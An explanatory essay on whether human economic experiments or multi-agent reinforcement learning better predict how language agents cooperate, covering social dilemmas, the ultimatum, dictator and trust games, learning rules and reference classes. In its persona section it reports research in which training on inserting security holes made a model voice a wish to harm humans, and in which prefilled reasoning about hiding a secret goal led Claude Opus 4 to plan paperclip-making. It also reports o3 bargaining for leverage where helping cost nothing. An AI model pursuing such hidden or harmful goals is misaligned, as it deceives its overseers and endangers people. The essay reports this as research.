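# Human economic experiments or multi-agent reinforcement learning as a guide to how language agents cooperate

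## Two bodies of evidence about cooperation

Experimental economists study economic decisions by having people play games for real money under controlled rules. In deep multi-agent reinforcement learning (deep MARL), a branch of machine learning, researchers use rewards to train several neural networks that act in a shared environment. Researchers in both fields study situations in which the parties' interests partly conflict, and they have gathered evidence on when cooperation appears and when it fails.

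Either body of evidence might help predict the behaviour of language agents, which are language models that choose actions, alone or among other agents, on the basis of text. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* describes a shift in AI use from one model serving one user towards many systems that deal with each other, and from mostly shared aims towards mixed ones. Human societies limit conflicts between people's aims with norms, laws and evolved dispositions, but most of the equivalents for AI agents do not yet exist. Predictions of how these agents will treat each other therefore have to rely on older evidence about people or trained networks, and the two do not behave alike.

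### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do so. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

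| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p points on average and defecting earns 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Defecting therefore earns one point more whatever p is, so mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Two players who defect get 1 point each, though they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

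The general definition uses four payoffs: the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, the sucker's payoff S for cooperating with a defector, and the temptation T for defecting on a cooperator. A game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S (so that steady cooperation beats taking turns exploiting each other), and if at least one of two further inequalities holds: T > R, which Leibo and colleagues call greed, or P > S, which they call fear. The prisoner's dilemma has both. The distinction matters in practice because learning that a partner intends to cooperate removes the fear but not the greed.

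### How an economic experiment works

*The Method of Experimental Economics* (Croson, 2005) describes the usual procedure. The experimenter recruits volunteers from across a university and pays them in cash immediately afterwards. The amount depends on their own and their counterparts' choices, and averages about the hourly wage of a campus job. Experimenters pay participants because economic theory predicts what people do when they face real payoffs, not what they say they would do. The instructions are deliberately neutral. They ask participants to divide tokens between two accounts and don't mention a cause such as cleaning up the city's water, since a participant who wants to look public-spirited might respond to the words and ignore the payoffs. Economists also refuse to lie to participants, who would otherwise stop believing that their choices determine their pay.

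Anonymity serves a similar purpose. If players do not know whom they face, neither friendship nor fear of reprisal can explain their generosity. Some experimenters also prevent themselves from seeing what each player chose. Gneezy reports in *Experimental methods*, a 2026 critical review, that when Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Moore examined this double secrecy in a game about giving money away, it seemed to make participants doubt that the recipient existed.

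To find out what a rule does, experimenters change only that rule. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which participants were randomly assigned to a treatment group, whose members could punish low contributors, or a control group, whose members could not. Any systematic difference between the groups is therefore due to the option to punish.

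In a review, Gneezy cites replication rates of 61 percent for economic experiments and 36 percent for psychological ones. Gneezy thinks economists' stricter procedures probably explain the difference, but also argues that economists now follow their rules too rigidly.

The central finding is that people depart from self-interested equilibrium in regular ways, which makes the record useful for forecasting. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) studied games that people played only once, each with a version in which behaviour fitted the equilibrium. When they changed the payoffs, behaviour moved far from the theoretical prediction, generally in the direction that intuition about the payoffs would suggest. In *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, Camerer and Fehr trace much of the pattern to a mixture of types. Some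 people care only about their own payoff and others also care about their partners', and the rules of the game decide which type determines the group's behaviour. A selfish minority can lead a whole group to stop cooperating if its conduct gives the majority reason to copy it. Under other rules, a minority who care about others can lead the group to cooperate.

### How a deep MARL agent learns

Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind provide a clear example of the evidence from multi-agent reinforcement learning. In their game Gathering, two players move around a small grid and collect apples worth one point each. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, and its only benefit is that it leaves more apples for the shooter.

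Each player is a separate small neural network, with two hidden layers of 32 units, which takes in a picture of the nearby squares and puts out a score for each of eight actions. At the start the scores are meaningless and every move is random. As training goes on, the share of random moves falls to one in ten, and otherwise the player takes the action with the highest score. The training algorithm corrects the scores from experience by a rule called Q-learning:

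Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the current score of action a in situation s, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the next situation. The bracketed term is the gap between the current score and a new estimate of the action's value, which combines the immediate reward with the best score available afterwards. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap each update closes, and the discount γ (0.99 in Gathering) sets how much later rewards count. Leibo and colleagues ran this process for 40 million steps. The networks received no examples of human games and no explanation of what the beam was for.

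Such an agent is a naive learner, meaning it maximizes its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. If the rival starts to shoot back, the naive learner's scores for certain situations fall, but the algorithm doesn't represent the rival as another learner that might respond if the agent behaved differently.

Deep MARL also includes agents of other designs. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) divides the field into a team-based branch and a mixed-motive branch, where each agent has its own reward and the games have many poor equilibria in which learners can settle. Much of the mixed-motive research develops ways to get learners out of these equilibria. Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that agents trained on individual reward,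 unlike humans, converge to selfish and mutually harmful behaviour. They add a term to the training objective that favours sticking with the status quo over constant switching, and cooperation then evolves in several simple games. Such results are evidence of what a designer can bring about, but naive learners provide the relevant evidence for predicting what happens when nobody has designed for cooperation.

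### How a language agent comes about

A language agent is trained differently. A developer first trains a very large network on an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, to predict the next fragment of a passage from the text before it. The result is a base model, which can continue any text plausibly. The developer then turns it into an assistant through post-training, using examples of good answers, people's or other models' preferences between answers, or rewards for success at tasks. A reasoning model goes through a further stage, usually of reinforcement learning, in which it learns to write out long reasoning before it answers.

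To have a language model play the prisoner's dilemma, a researcher writes a prompt that describes the rules and payoffs and asks for a choice. A program extracts the choice from the reply and adds the result to the text before the next round. In most such experiments the network does not change during the game, so anything that resembles learning comes from the growing transcript. A language model can make a sensible move in the first round of a game described to it only in a paragraph, whereas a reinforcement learning agent needs millions of steps to learn to move sensibly in Gathering.

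This way of playing has its own problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that changes in framing can greatly alter a model's behaviour even when the strategic structure stays the same, and that the classic games are so well known that they presumably appear in the training text. A model that defects in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore be reproducing the textbook answer. The foundation also warns that a model too weak to pursue a goal can look cooperative by accident, and that today's models, which are fine-tuned to be helpful and harmless, may reveal little about agents trained for other purposes. Croson's rule about money raises another problem. A model never receives the dollars it reads about, so by the standards of experimental economics its choices are answers to a hypothetical question.

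### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases used to forecast a new one. Good forecasters tend to start with it. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) relays an example from the book *Superforecasting*. When asked whether a particular family owns a pet, good forecasters start with the share of American households that do, about 62 percent, before considering the details of the family.

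The choice of reference class can change the answer a great deal. For example, a traveller with a 6 a.m. flight in July could start with a figure from the motoring club AAA Northeast, which reports that 72 percent of US flights left on time between June and August 2025. That suggests a 28 percent chance of delay or cancellation. But the chance was one in nine for flights in the 6 a.m. hour, and it rose to one in three by 3 p.m. The traveller should use the figure for early flights, because this subset of summer flights is closer to the traveller's own flight and still large.

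Harder cases arise when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a rodeo that 99 percent of attendees entered without paying. The rate was 10 percent among former Boy Scouts and 33 percent among Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there, and the statistics do not settle which rate to apply to him. Philosophers once thought this was a defect of the theory that equates probabilities with frequencies. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the rival theories have the same problem.

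A language agent is in Alfred's position, or a slightly worse one, since it is neither a person nor a small network that started from random moves. It resembles both because its training text came largely from people and reward shaped part of its later training. How much weight each resemblance deserves is a question about causes, but it can also be approached empirically. Roth and Tolbert show that when two forecasting models face many cases, the outcomes of the cases on which they disagree must count against at least one of them. Alfred was the only member of his class, but language agents have now played a fair number of games. The mathematical result assumes large samples, so a handful of games can only roughly imitate it, but it still points to games in which people and naive learners behave differently.

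### The rational player

Game theory supplies another candidate, the perfectly rational player, who understands the rules completely, cares only about the payoffs, expects the same of everyone else and plays a Nash equilibrium. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, this player defects. A naive learner whose partner behaves consistently also ends up defecting, because defection keeps scoring one point higher. A language model's defection is therefore not enough to show that it resembles a reinforcement learner, since the model might instead have worked out the equilibrium or learned it from its training text.

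Reinforcement learners can behave differently from the rational players of game theory. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which two simple Q-learners reach high cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, provided they retain past experience and give weight to future rewards. A rational player who knows which round is last defects throughout, because cooperating in the last round cannot bring later rewards, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. If nobody knows when the game will end, many equilibria exist, some of them cooperative, so the theory predicts little.

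### Level, direction and course

The simplest test of a reference class is whether it predicts the level of cooperation. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a good measure of how close a prediction comes, called completeness. Avoidable error is the gap between the error of a naive guess and that of the best achievable prediction, and completeness is the share of this gap that a forecast removes. Suppose a language model cooperates 90 percent of the time, the naive guess was 50 percent and the human record suggested 80 percent. The guess is off by 40 points and the human record by 10, so if perfect prediction were possible, the human record would score 30/40, or 0.75. Few studies of language agents report enough to calculate completeness properly, but it is still worth asking how well a naive guess would have done. Level is also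 the easiest test to pass by luck, since training a model to be agreeable may raise its cooperation to the human average for reasons unrelated to how people reach it.

A more demanding test is whether cooperation moves in the predicted direction when the rules change. If the reward for mutual cooperation in the table above rises from 3 points to 3.9, defection still earns more points, so the rational player still defects. The work of Goeree and Holt suggests that people might cooperate more. Changing the wording of the instructions separates the candidates further. It makes no difference to the rational player, or to a network that learned from pictures of a grid and receives no words. It does affect people, which is why economists word their instructions neutrally.

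The two bodies of evidence also differ in how play changes over repeated rounds. People may start out cooperating at a high rate and then decline, or they may settle into a stable arrangement, and experiments have recorded which happens under which rules. A naive reinforcement learner starts at random, which in a game with two actions means cooperating about half the time, and its behavior drifts over thousands of rounds or more. This makes it awkward to compare with a language model that plays ten rounds. A researcher can compare the model with the learner's whole training history or with its finished policy, which would play in its settled way from the first round, and the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions.

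Groups with the same average cooperation rate can differ in how individuals behave. A rate of 50 percent can come from ten people who each cooperate at random half the time, or from five who always cooperate and five who never do. Camerer and Fehr argue that this difference also affects the group, because under the right rules a minority can change how everyone else behaves. Ten copies of one language model with the same prompt may match the human average without containing such a minority. A change of rules that transforms a human group could then have little effect on the copies.

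## Why a language agent might behave more like a person than like a trained game player

The argument for forecasting language agents from human experiments has four steps:

1. A language model's social behaviour comes mainly from text that people wrote.
2. Developers mostly have not used rewards to train their deployed agents on the particular dilemmas those agents face.
3. Such an agent therefore acts by judging what fits the situation, as people often do.
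4. Records of how people played should therefore forecast its choices better than records of networks that learned the same games from reward.

The conclusion is comparative, so human data could predict a language agent's behaviour poorly and still be the better guide, as long as reward-trained networks predict it even less well.

### Choosing by what fits

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) propose a theory of human decisions that does not use a numerical reward. Leibo has also worked on multi-agent reinforcement learning, and led the study of reward-trained networks in Gathering. Following March and Olsen, they model a person as answering three questions: What sort of situation is this? What sort of person am I? What would someone like me do here? The person then acts on the answer to the third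 question.

In the theory, each person has something like a language model in the brain, which receives memories and current observations as text. It works by pattern completion, which means predicting what comes next from what came before. Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that a friend asked her to save the apple, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. She never calculates a value for either fruit. When a person retrieves the same memory often enough, the network itself changes, and the behavior becomes a habit that needs no reminder.

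Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people, and that reward theories can be stretched to fit the same facts. They argue that their own theory is simpler, because the modeller doesn't have to invent a reward function and can explain where tastes come from. They also think reward theories have trouble explaining the effects of talk. These theories usually predict that players will ignore promises that don't change the payoffs, but in laboratories, people who have met and talked play very differently from anonymous strangers who cannot communicate. The argument can be tested on language agents, because if they choose what fits the situation, even a non-binding conversation before a dilemma should change their play.

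The theory gives the argument less support than it seems to. Leibo and colleagues built their model of people out of language models, and they describe their method as treating humans like AIs and AIs like humans. Because the theory assumes that people and language models are alike, it cannot also be independent evidence that they are.

Leibo and colleagues also show that a pattern completer can imitate a reward maximizer. If the text states that the goal of the game is to maximize r, describes the current state, and asks what the player does next, a powerful enough network will continue with the maximizing move. The theory can therefore explain both a considerate player and a ruthless one, but it does not predict which will appear. That depends on the patterns in the training text and on the prompt. Leibo and colleagues note that a one-line description of an agent's moral character can change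 how it plays a social dilemma.

### The Assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) tries to identify which pattern an AI assistant completes. All three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In their account, a base model learns to continue text about a huge range of characters, and to do this well, it must represent what those characters believe and want. Post-training then selects and refines one character, called the Assistant. Users mostly interact with this character, so its traits are a good basis for predicting what the system will do.

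Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from training that had surprisingly broad effects. When researchers trained a model to slip security holes into code in response to ordinary requests, it also began to express a desire to harm humans. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who plants vulnerabilities is more likely to be malicious, so the training made a malicious character more probable. The broad change did not occur when researchers changed the training prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, which fits this explanation because writing such code on request is not a sign of malice.

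Researchers have also found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. If so, the best human comparison for a language agent might be a conscientious professional at work, rather than the students recruited for most economic experiments.

Much of this evidence existed before Marks and colleagues wrote their account, which might also have fit the opposite results. If the model had stayed benign, someone could have explained that many honest programmers write insecure code out of carelessness, although the training examples do look more like sabotage than sloppiness. Predictions made before the experiments would be a better test.

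Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. The shoggoth view, named after an alien monster, is at one extreme and holds that the network has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. The operating system view is at the other and holds that the network only runs a simulation, and that any goals belong to the characters in it. On the router view, which lies between them, post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might switch characters until one held the user's attention. Each reply would look human even though the sequence of replies served the reward. In a social dilemma, human data might then predict how each character plays but not which character will appear.

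One experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against the purest version of the operating system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads led to a probability problem of a kind the model prefers, and tails to a harmful programming task. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model typically gave each outcome about 50 percent. So post-training had changed the model's predictions even for text outside the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues suggest, without claiming to know, that the Assistant's traits may have leaked into other text.

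### What the training text contains

Even if a model's behaviour comes from human text, that text is a poor record of how people behave. It includes game theory textbooks that recommend defection, novels full of betrayal, and stories about machines. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening words of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which were about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock goal of dangerous AI in stories about machines. People wrote those stories, but no experimenter would find that goal among human participants.

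A model may also apply a pattern from ordinary human life in the wrong place. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines teams in which agents could help a teammate without losing anything, so unconditional cooperation beat any trading strategy. Across 45 runs, OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage", "bargaining position" and "negotiate" 373 times in its private reasoning. The paper acknowledges that written reasoning may rationalize a choice instead of causing it, but o3's failure still resembles that of a person who brings business habits to a shared task. A network trained by reward on that task would probably have learned to help, because helping led to more reward. The episode fits the idea that language agents act on familiar patterns, but predicting it would have required knowing which pattern o3 would apply.

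Models also cooperate more when the prompt is in English than when it is in Arabic or Mandarin, according to a finding by Proverbio and colleagues cited in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026). A forecaster who relies on human data has to decide whether speakers of those languages differ in the same way, or whether the models learned from different kinds of text in each language.

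The share of human text in training data is also likely to fall. Leibo and colleagues expect that most data on the internet will soon come at least partly from AI models. Later models would then learn some of their social conduct from earlier ones, and their norms could drift away from human norms.

### How much reward training there is

In 2024, Leibo and colleagues wrote that the most powerful AI systems had all learned by imitating human language rather than through reinforcement learning. They illustrated the difference with a cleaning robot that must throw away candy wrappers but keep stray phones. Safety researchers once worried about how to put that distinction into a reward function, but a designer can now tell a language model to behave as a human janitor would.

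The contrast has since weakened, because developers use much more reinforcement learning, especially to train reasoning models. Marks and colleagues write that post-training grew substantially during 2025. To them, the persona model seemed to predict assistants' behaviour as well as before, though they did not measure this. They also expect that a further massive increase in post-training would give networks more opportunity to acquire goals that belong to no character. Such goals are possible, since networks that started from random settings have learned superhuman chess and Go without human examples.

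It is unclear how much post-training teaches models. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities. But they also cite a study in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

The second step of the argument claims only that reward training on the dilemma the agent faces is rare, not that reinforcement learning is rare in general. A model rewarded for passing software tests has had no chance to discover what happens when it takes too many fish from a shared lake. The objection succeeds only if training on other tasks carries over to the dilemma, for example by teaching the model to treat any number in the prompt as a score to maximize. Even then, the model might resemble game theory's rational player, who reasons from the rules,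 more than the naive learner, who needs experience of the game.

### Similar choices, different processes

Two agents can make the same choices for different reasons, then act differently when circumstances change. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests for this in a collective-risk dilemma, where group members decide how much to contribute to avert a possible shared loss. If every player is a copy of the same model, an agent that weighs the risk may play the same way as one that follows a fixed rule. The experimenters therefore varied the risk and also had models play with scripted partners.

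In one test, the partners' behaviour made every contribution a loss, so the best response was to contribute nothing. Every model still contributed something, and two continued after the outcome was settled. In another test, the experimenters told the models that only their own payoff mattered. This removed most of the contributions they had been making at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then went from contributing little at low risk to contributing its fair share at high risk.

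These models did not behave like networks that had learned the game from reward, which would have stopped contributing after enough experience with those partners. That doesn't mean the models behaved like people, because a model with a fixed habit of contributing could match the human average at one level of risk and miss it at the next.

*AI Behavioral Science* (2025) raises the same problem for economists who infer an agent's objective from its choices. Their inference holds only for the contexts and prompts in which they observed those choices, and whether it transfers to others is an empirical question. A forecaster doesn't need to know the process that actually produces the agent's choices if the game stays the same. But human data are most useful for situations in which nobody has yet tested the agent.

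### People as reinforcement learners

The argument so far has treated people and reinforcement learners as separate classes, but economists have long used simple reinforcement learning to describe people. The best-known attempt is by Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*. Their player starts with a number for each available strategy, called a propensity. After using strategy k and earning a payoff x, the player adds x to that strategy's propensity and leaves the others alone:

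q_k(t + 1) = q_k(t) + x

The chance of choosing strategy k is its share of the total:

p_k(t) = q_k(t) / Σ_j q_j(t)

Strategies that have earned high payoffs become more likely to be chosen. Because the total of past payoffs keeps growing, each new payoff has less effect than the last, so learning is fast at first and then slows.

Roth and Erev compared this rule and some variants with human play in three games. In a market game, nine buyers typically bid for one object, and theory predicts that the seller will get nearly all the gains. In the ultimatum game, one player demands a share of a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Theory predicts that the first player will get nearly all of the sum, since a purely self-interested responder would accept any positive amount. In the best shot game, the first player can leave the second to pay for a good that benefits both.

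People played each game ten times against changing opponents. By the tenth round of the market game, the share of bids at the highest feasible prices ranged from almost 40 percent to over 70 percent across the four countries studied. In the best shot game, first players learned to contribute nothing if they knew the other side's payoffs. Demands in the ultimatum game stayed far from the prediction. The most common first demand was half the money in all four countries. By the tenth round, it was still half in the United States and Slovenia, but it had risen to 60 percent in Israel and was split between 55 and 60 percent in Japan.

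The same learning rule reproduced the main features of all three games, though it contains no concern for fairness. The payoffs in the ultimatum game help explain why. In Roth and Erev's simplified version, the proposer demands d out of 10, and the responder sets the highest demand they will accept. Both choose whole numbers from 1 to 9. If responders initially set their limits at random, they accept a demand of d with probability (10 − d)/9. The demand earns d(10 − d)/9 on average, which is 1 for a demand of 9 and about 2.8 for a demand of 5, so proposers soon learn to make moderate demands. Responders gain only 1 point by accepting a demand of 9, so they have little reason to accept it more often.

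The starting point mattered a great deal in this game. When Roth and Erev estimated the initial propensities from each country's early play, play in the simulated countries diverged much as it had in the real ones. They did not try to explain why people began as they did. One version of the rule did move towards the extreme ultimatum result, but only in very long simulations of up to a million rounds. Roth and Erev argue that the intermediate term is the relevant one for understanding people.

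A reinforcement learner that begins with human habits and plays for ten rounds can look like a person. The networks in Gathering started without human habits and played for much longer. A language agent's first move comes largely from human text, and it usually plays few rounds, so it is closer in both respects to Roth and Erev's players than to those networks. By the same reasoning, human data should become less useful for predicting an agent's behavior the longer a developer trains it by reward on the game itself.

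Later work supports the overlap but not the idea that people learn only by reinforcement. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games* describes a model that combines reinforcement with beliefs about what others will do. When fitted to three sets of experimental data, this model generally outperformed reinforcement alone. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) gives reinforcement more support. It studies moody conditional cooperation, in which people's response to their neighbours' cooperation depends on whether they themselves cooperated last time. Among the mechanisms tested, only reinforcement learning explained why this pattern persists. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) also reports that simulations of Q-learners help predict when pairs of people will come to cooperate.

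*Online Learning in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to Mimic Human Behavior* (2020) made a larger comparison, fitting several kinds of algorithm to 168,386 human decisions. Here the more elaborate reinforcement learning algorithms gave the opposite result, and all seemed to learn to defect. Two simpler bandit algorithms, which keep a running score for each action and ignore the wider situation, best matched the decline in human cooperation. So a forecaster can infer little from the label "reinforcement learning" without knowing the algorithm, its starting point and the amount of training.

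### From models to people, and from people to models

*BehaviorBench* (2026) calls the behavioural science of AI "inherently bidirectional". Some researchers use language models as silicon subjects, studying the models to draw conclusions about people. Forecasters of language agents do the reverse, using evidence about people to predict how agents will behave. Both rely on models resembling people, but forecasters can work with a weaker resemblance. Researchers who use silicon subjects could usually have recruited people, so the models have to be nearly as good as human participants. Someone forecasting an agent that does not exist yet cannot measure it, so the human evidence only has to be the best available.

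*Predicting Human Cooperation* (2016) presents a model, built from the same number of human decisions, that used only information about each game's structure to predict play in experimental designs left out of its calibration. This gives the human record a practical advantage, because a forecaster can produce a human benchmark for a new repeated prisoner's dilemma without first running the experiment.

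Some failures of silicon subjects don't make it harder to forecast how an agent will behave. *AI Behavioral Science* notes that AI-generated responses can over-represent young, high-income people. This ruins a simulated survey of the whole population, but a forecaster can give more weight to experiments with young, well-off participants. Similarly, a model cannot stand in for a population if its answers cluster too tightly around the human average. That average still predicts what one agent will do, though not how a group of copies will behave.

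A model that has memorized a famous experiment can teach researchers nothing new about people, and it makes human data look like a better guide to language agents' behavior than they are. The model's agreement with human results will be closest in the classic games, where the most human data exist, and may vanish in an unfamiliar game.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models chose which goals to practise differently from people, and that instructing them to act as human participants made little difference. The failed instruction matters only for silicon subjects, models used in place of human participants, because a company has no reason to tell its purchasing agent to imitate a volunteer in an experiment. The difference in goal choice does count against using human behaviour to predict how agents will behave. It persisted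 when the experimenters replaced meaningful words with nonsense words, so the wording of the task doesn't explain it. However, the task involved no conflict of interest with another player, so it is only indirect evidence about cooperation.

The biggest problem for forecasting how language agents cooperate is that their behavior changes between model generations. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found that cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent over four generations, while cooperation by Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. The human record gives one fixed number for a given game, which must miss at least one of the two OpenAI figures by 24 points or more. A fixed forecast from reward-trained networks has the same problem, so this instability weakens the case for human data without strengthening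 the case for those networks.

Running the economists' games on each new model may be more useful than relying on how people played them. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on six games from behavioural economics, and how the models played helped predict how well teams of them later did on scientific tasks. The prediction did not use human scores on those games.

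## Dividing and entrusting money: dictator, ultimatum and trust games

The dictator, ultimatum and trust games measure whether people will give up money for a stranger. A purely self-interested player has one clear way to play each game, so generosity is easy to see.

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum, such as $10, and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. A self-interested player gives nothing.

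In the ultimatum game, which Roth and Erev also studied, the responder can reject the proposer's offer, leaving both with nothing. If both players are self-interested, the proposer offers as little as possible and the responder accepts. An even split can also be a Nash equilibrium. If the responder would refuse anything below half and the proposer offers half, neither gains by changing strategy alone. Game theorists usually dismiss this equilibrium because the threat to refuse isn't credible. A self-interested responder who received a low offer would take it.

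In the trust game, the first player (the trustor) can send any part of the $10 to the second (the trustee). The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee can return any part of the tripled sum. A self-interested trustee returns nothing, so a trustor who expects this sends nothing. The players then have $10 between them, instead of the $30 they would have had if the trustor had sent everything.

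Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, show that people are more generous than this. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis found that dictators give about 28 percent on average, though more than a third give nothing and about one in six give exactly half. Oosterbeek and colleagues put the average ultimatum offer at about 40 percent. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Decoding fairness* that responders often reject offers below 20 percent. Proposers are probably generous partly out of caution, since people give less when the other player can't reject the offer.

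Johnson and Mislin found that people in the trust game send about 50 percent of their money and that trustees return about 37 percent of what they receive. If the trustor starts with $10, the $5 sent is tripled to $15 and the trustee returns $5.55, so the average trustor gains only 55 cents by trusting a stranger.

### Envy and guilt as numbers

In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple account of why people refuse money. Their player cares about the payoff x but also dislikes inequality, whichever side benefits from it:

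U = x − α · (how much more the other player has) − β · (how much less the other player has)

The weight α measures envy, and β measures something like guilt. Suppose a responder has an envy weight of 0.5 and the proposer offers s dollars out of 10. The proposer would keep 10 − s, which is 10 − 2s more than the responder gets. Accepting is therefore worth

s − 0.5(10 − 2s) = 2s − 5.

Refusing is worth zero, because both players get nothing and there is no inequality. This responder therefore accepts only if 2s − 5 is at least zero, which requires an offer of at least $2.50. The responder rejects $2, for example, because the $6 gap hurts as much as losing $3. In general, the lowest acceptable offer is 10α/(1 + 2α), which rises towards $5 as envy grows but never reaches it, so even an extremely envious responder accepts an even split.

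The same formula predicts that dictators give either nothing or half. A dictator who gives g dollars, up to half, has a utility of (10 − g) − β(10 − 2g). If β is below 0.5, each dollar given away lowers utility, so the dictator gives nothing. If β is above 0.5, each dollar raises utility until the split is even. The formula therefore predicts that nobody gives $2.80, and that an average of 28 percent comes from some people who give nothing and others who give half. Real dictators also choose amounts in between, so the formula is too simple, but it shows that the average gift need not be what a typical person gives.

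### Fairness and trust among Q-learners

Players who care only about reward can also arrive at fair splits, as Roth and Erev's simulated proposers did. *Decoding fairness* describes another way to reach them, in which two Q-learners repeatedly play the ultimatum game together and take turns as proposer.

Each learner had one table of scores for proposing and another for responding. Each table had nine rows, one for each combination of offer and minimum demand in the previous round, and three columns, one for each possible action. In the main simulations, the learners could offer or demand 30, 50 or 80 percent. They updated their scores with the same Q-learning rule as the agents in Gathering, chose an action at random 1 percent of the time, and played for 100 million rounds.

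The even split became dominant when the learners retained old experience (a low learning rate, such as 0.1) and gave weight to future rewards (a high discount factor, such as 0.9). Learners that forgot quickly or gave future rewards little weight usually settled on the low offer and accepted it. The outcome also depended on the size of the low offer. If it was 10 percent, almost all play became fair, but if it was 45 percent, the learners chose the low and even splits about equally often. Offers below 20 percent failed about 80 percent of the time, which resembles human behaviour.

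Zheng and colleagues trace the result to a kind of bargaining. During the first 60,000 rounds or so, combinations that end in refusal die out. A responder who is receiving the low share sometimes demands half instead, forfeiting that round's payoff. If the proposer then raises the offer, both learners settle on the even split. If not, the responder goes back to accepting the low offer. Refusing thus gives the responder a chance of higher payoffs in later rounds with the same partner. People, however, refuse low offers even when they play a stranger only once. Although the learners and the people behave alike, a forecaster would expect the learners to stop refusing in a one-round game.

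*Decoding trust* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, has a similar design. The trustor sends everything or nothing, and the trustee returns half or nothing. If the trustor starts with 1 and sends it, both players end with 1.5 when the trustee returns half, but the trustee ends with 3 and the trustor with nothing when the trustee keeps it all. Trust and repayment again became common only if the learning rate was low and the discount factor was high.

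Trust fell for about the first hundred rounds, as trustees learned that betrayal paid more and trustors learned to keep their money. Betrayal then lost its advantage because betrayed trustors stopped investing. Trustees began to repay, which made trusting profitable, and trust rose. A forecaster would therefore predict suspicion from the behavior at round 100 but trust from the finished policy.

Both studies used small tables rather than the neural networks of deep MARL. With a small table, a learner can try every action in every situation many times, which is impossible for a network trained in a large, changing environment. The results show that reward alone can produce fairness and trust, but they are only indirect evidence of how deep MARL agents would play. The dictator game needs no simulation, because if the recipient can never respond, every dollar given away is lost reward. A reward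 learner therefore ends up giving nothing, whatever its learning settings.

### From rejecting low offers to accepting a dollar

In the first well-known test of a language model in the ultimatum game, human results appeared to be an excellent guide to the model's behavior. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) wrote short scenes, such as one in which Mr. Wagner offers Ms. Huang $4 out of $10. Each scene stopped just before the recipient's decision, and they compared the probabilities the model assigned to "accept" and "reject". They tested 10,000 pairs of names with every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10.

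Acceptance rates simulated with text-davinci-002, a now outdated OpenAI model, closely followed those of humans. The simulated people rarely accepted offers of 0 or 10 percent and almost always accepted half or more. Smaller models accepted good and bad offers at about the same rate. Acceptance also varied with the players' names. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman 60 percent of the time on average, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man 20 percent of the time.

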